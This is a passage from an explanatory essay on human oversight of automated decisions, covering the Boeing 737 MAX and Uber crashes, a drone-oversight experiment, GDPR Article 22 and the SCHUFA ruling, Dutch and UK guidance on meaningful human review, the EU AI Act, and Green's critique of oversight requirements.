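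A person is in a moral crumple zone only if they take the blame for something they had little control over. Operators can also be at fault. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The term only partly fits her, because the car's warning came too late to help but she could have braked earlier if she had been watching the road.

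### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it soon after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta. The pilots brought the nose back up more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

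The pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. They could still stop it with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. Boeing expected pilots to mistake the problem for a familiar fault and use these switches. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew had used them and landed safely. But the familiar fault moves the controls continuously, while MCAS stopped and started, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings.

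Boeing and the American aviation regulator then reminded pilots of the switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that adjusted the controls manually. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots came under suspicion early. After the first crash, Boeing pointed out that Indonesia's preliminary report did not state whether the crew had used the switches. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, claimed that pilots had not always completely followed the procedures. Sam Graves, an American congressman, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

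The investigations found much more wrong with the aircraft and its approval. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manual. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without simulating the other warnings. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two employees had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion.

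The investigators did not clear the pilots completely. Indonesian investigators also criticised how the Lion Air crew worked together. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that it gave too little coverage to the crew's actions.

Still, the pilots fit Elish's description fairly well. They had a power they lacked the knowledge or time to use, and powerful people blamed them for not using it. The blame did not last, because independent investigators had the flight recorders and years to work. A caseworker accused of missing an error has no comparable investigation to protect her.

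Relying on the operator can also delay a repair. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months between the crashes, on the assumption that pilots who knew about the switches could handle MCAS. Similarly, an office that blames a careless reviewer for a wrong stop has less reason to look for the mislabelled payroll data that caused it.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. It always left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth,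 every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, among whom there was no significant difference. Those with one action also made better decisions in the first nine videos, which is unsurprising because they only had to accept it. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. Participants very rarely rejected every action.

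It is less clear whether participants shifted the responsibility to the developer or the AI. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports no change in the AI's responsibility, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in their study, people with a choice felt more responsible than people without one even though nobody could have prevented the final crash, whether they had two actions available or six. An organisation could exploit this by giving its overseers a choice that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, and consider oversight based on them neither effective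 nor morally responsible.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt when using a simulated drone, not who deserved blame. Feeling responsible may not make someone more careful. Still, the experiment gives organisations a reason to ask overseers what they think they are accountable for and compare their answers with what they can change.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

European data protection law puts its duties on organisations, not on the employee who checks a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use people's data. Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the automatic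 refusal of an online loan application as an example of a similarly serious effect.

The controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. A benefits office would normally need a law, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent when they need the money.

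Under guidelines the European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an office cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone sign every decision. The person's involvement must be meaningful, so a decision remains solely automated if the reviewer approves every score as a matter of form.

The European Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, this applies even if a person makes the final decision.

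The court was concerned about a gap in accountability. If only the bank had made a decision, only the bank would have had to explain it, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The ruling gives the duty to explain a score to whoever knows how it was calculated. It also means that having a person make the final decision may not be enough for an organisation to avoid Article 22.

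The ruling does not define "strongly". A high acceptance rate is not enough to show that a reviewer relied strongly on the score, because a careful reviewer also agrees with a good system most of the time. Better evidence would be whether the reviewer consulted anything besides the score and whether that ever changed the decision.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and insufficient information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber had used automated systems to suspend drivers suspected of fraud and deactivate drivers with low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It also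 said that it had ended both practices by 2022 and that people now review such decisions.

### What the Dutch authority counts as meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final text. Reviewers, whom the authority calls assessors, should consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs. They need manageable workloads and real authority to override. The organisation should train them, write down its policies, and monitor measures such as the override rate.

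*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, includes examples of assessors noticing what an algorithm missed. An algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, but an assessor can see that he had a dentist's appointment. Another treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud, but an assessor sees a misplaced comma. If the assessor has no room to judge which information is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

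The draft also shows how an employer's interests can undermine a review. In one example, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. These assessors might have every document and the power to approve any claim, but still not be free to judge each one on its merits.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the consultation, reports that some organisations asked how to prevent the assessor from being held responsible for the whole process. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final guidance and describes it as practical help. The guidance does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly.

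Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies do not need a specific law to use an algorithm only to pick files for review, if they have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess the selected cases. In August 2025, the authority asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against such conditions. According to its letter (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), selection as a risk may have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention.

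In its response, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) acknowledges the authority's concern that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it was. Meaningful intervention can be hard to prove, so an office needs records of what its reviewers did as well as a role description of what they should do.

### The UK's reformed rules

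The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new rules came into force on 5 February 2026. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations may now automate significant decisions, but tight restrictions remain on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

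ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, lists what a person should do or have for her involvement to be meaningful:

- **Review:** she assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome.
- **Influence:** she is able to affect the outcome.
- **Authority:** she has the discretion and authority to change the decision.
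- **Competence:** she has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
- **Evidence:** she takes the relevant data and factors into account.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case and before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

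In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that it was making them. In one case, software rated applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but she concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same process can therefore be solely automated for some applicants and not for others.

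If the benefits office stops payments to 200 claimants without a review, those decisions are solely automated, however carefully staff review the other 300 recommended stops. Their lawfulness depends on the safeguards and, for a disability benefit, on the restrictions for health data. The office can avoid this problem by continuing payments until someone reads the file, though it will overpay some claimants.

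The office might instead have its caseworkers hurry through all 500 files. In the earlier example, this corrected fewer wrong stops than carefully reading 300 well-chosen files. An office that thinks the law requires more signatures could therefore make more mistakes. A review too hurried to consider the evidence would also fail the regulator's criteria.

The details may still change. The ICO expected to publish its final guidance on AI and automated decisions in the summer of 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still lists that guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a code of practice that courts must take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

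The regulator has also begun to consider AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it believes that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance, and it suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. In the benefits office, the claimant would then have a named person to contact about the letter to his employer, though that person would not be solely to blame.

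### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 sets design requirements that the provider must meet. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

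- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

The article requires the provider to make oversight possible, but the provider cannot make sure that anyone does it, so other duties fall to the deployer. The table also includes provider duties from Articles 13 and 72.

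| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing oversight | Designs the system and the oversight measures | Assigns overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Instructions | Explains the system's limits and the oversight measures | Takes steps to ensure that staff follow the instructions |
| During use | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs | Monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspends use if the system may present a serious risk |
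| People affected | Supplies information that helps the deployer explain an output, where relevant | Tells people that the system makes or assists decisions about them |

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. But European or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate, and mistakes by these authorities can get people detained. The rule also does not require the people verifying the identification to check any evidence besides the face.

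These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. For the uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment and benefits, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

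In 2023, critics objected that the 2021 draft of the AI Act left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The draft required the provider to make a system that people could oversee and the user to follow the instructions, but it did not require the user to choose competent overseers or give them any authority.

The final text fills part of this gap. Deployers must now choose suitable overseers and support them. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess how a system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe their oversight measures in that assessment.

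Nobody has an explicit duty to test whether a system and its overseers, under their actual workload, catch enough errors together. A provider could test its software with attentive volunteers, and a benefits office could then give it to trained caseworkers who have three minutes per file. Both might claim to have done their part. A regulator could reply that oversight which fails in practice is not "effective", or that the caseworkers lacked the necessary support. That would be a reasonable reading, but responsibility would be clearer if the deployer had to test the system and its overseers together.

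### Green's case against requiring oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such requirements can do more harm than good. He analysed 41 policies, about half of which restrict solely automated decisions. The rest emphasise an official's discretion or demand meaningful human input. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments may use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee the decisions.
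2. This condition protects the public only if people can provide the oversight.
3. The vast majority of research suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
4. The condition therefore creates a false sense of security, which legitimises faulty algorithms.
5. When an algorithm does harm, vendors and agencies can shift the blame to the official who should have caught the error.

Article 22 illustrates how the condition works, since adding meaningful human intervention takes a decision outside the article's restrictions. Much depends on the claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight. The experiments on review support this claim more strongly when people see only the algorithm's inputs than when they know something the algorithm does not, as the Allegheny County call workers did. The evidence shows that lawmakers should not assume oversight works, but it does not show that oversight can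 never work.

Green's claim that oversight requirements legitimise faulty algorithms is harder to support. Green would need cases in which an agency adopted a bad algorithm only because it could add a person to check the decisions. Without the requirement, some agencies might have used the same algorithm with nobody checking it, as Michigan's unemployment agency did for thousands of fraud findings. In those cases, the requirement would have made the algorithm somewhat safer, even if it also made the algorithm easier to defend.

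The 737 MAX case supports the point about blame, at least as a description of what companies try to do. Whether they succeed depends on who investigates. In an office, the organisation that defined the role often also decides who failed in it.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which the agency has to justify the whole arrangement before it starts. He accepts that some decisions need human judgement about individual circumstances. He does not conclude either that governments should let algorithms decide alone or that they should never use them.

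In the first stage, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human overseer. The agency must also provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes this justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed the justification and the responsible body has approved it.

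The benefits office could gather such evidence in a three-month trial in which the algorithm's recommendations have no effect on payments. The trial would compare caseworkers alone, the algorithm alone, and both together on the same kinds of file. The algorithm would make about 300 wrong recommendations in that time. If caseworkers reviewed all of them and caught 60%, the office would know the share they catch to within about 6 percentage points. Somebody would have to establish the right answer in every file, which would be expensive. Caseworkers might also be more careful during the trial than two years later, so the office would have to repeat parts of it.

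Public approval also has weaknesses. Few claimants will read a technical report, and an elected body can approve a document as carelessly as a caseworker can approve a stop. But a bad justification remains public, so an auditor or journalist can later compare it with what happened.

### Whether better design answers the objection

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of Green's evidence and still reject his conclusion. Sterz and colleagues would reply that an overseer without sufficient power or knowledge was never effective, so her failure does not count against oversight that meets their four conditions. Crootof and colleagues blame many failures on laws that require human involvement without giving the person a suitable role. The EDPS agrees with Green that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability, but it recommends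 ways to improve oversight.

A weakness of this reply is that no failure can count against oversight if every failure shows that the conditions were missing. Defenders of oversight would have to specify beforehand how much time, training and authority is enough, and then show that people who have these catch the errors. That is quite close to the evidence Green asks for.

People still disagree about what an agency should do before it has the evidence. Green would make it wait, while someone who trusts good design might let it start with careful oversight and improve as it goes. Waiting makes more sense if the algorithm can stop someone's income than if it only suggests which letters to answer first. But caseworkers make mistakes without an algorithm too, and if the existing decisions are bad, waiting prolongs the harm.

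Green's evidence is about accuracy, so it does not count against oversight meant to respect people's dignity. But an agency that holds hearings for this purpose should not present them as protection against the algorithm's mistakes.

### Audits and the right to contest

Green's proposal deals mainly with whether an agency should adopt an algorithm. Once the algorithm is in use, audits can show whether the reviewers are doing their job. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, advises organisations to log what reviewers do and why, test a sample of decisions, and have a way to re-examine a bad reviewer's cases. It also suggests mystery shopping, in which the organisation supplies misleading information to check that reviewers think for themselves.

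An audit can show that reviewers miss half of the wrongly stopped payments, but it does not restore anyone's payment unless the office reopens the files. It is therefore a poor substitute for review when a single mistake does serious harm. It may be enough when mistakes are small and reversible, as when a fraud filter blocks a bank card.

People cannot effectively contest a decision if they cannot find out how the organisation reached it. In February 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to someone's data, according to Rijo. A company cannot refuse simply by calling them a trade secret, and must let the authority or court weigh the competing interests. Under Dutch draft guidelines, the purpose of an explanation is to let people check their data, obtain human intervention and challenge the result, according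 to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions.

Letting claimants contest decisions works better alongside review than in place of it. In the earlier example, caseworkers who read 300 well-chosen files corrected 48 of the 100 wrong stops. Suppose half of the other 52 claimants complain, along with a tenth of those whose payments the office rightly stopped. If new reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the contested files, they will correct about 16 more, for a total of 64. The office will need time for about 65 extra reviews a month, and 36 people will still lose payments they were entitled to.

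These figures apply only if the second reviewer is as careful as the first and does not simply defer to her. The person who hears a complaint needs the same power, information and time as any other reviewer. Without them, she may take the blame for the second decision as well.
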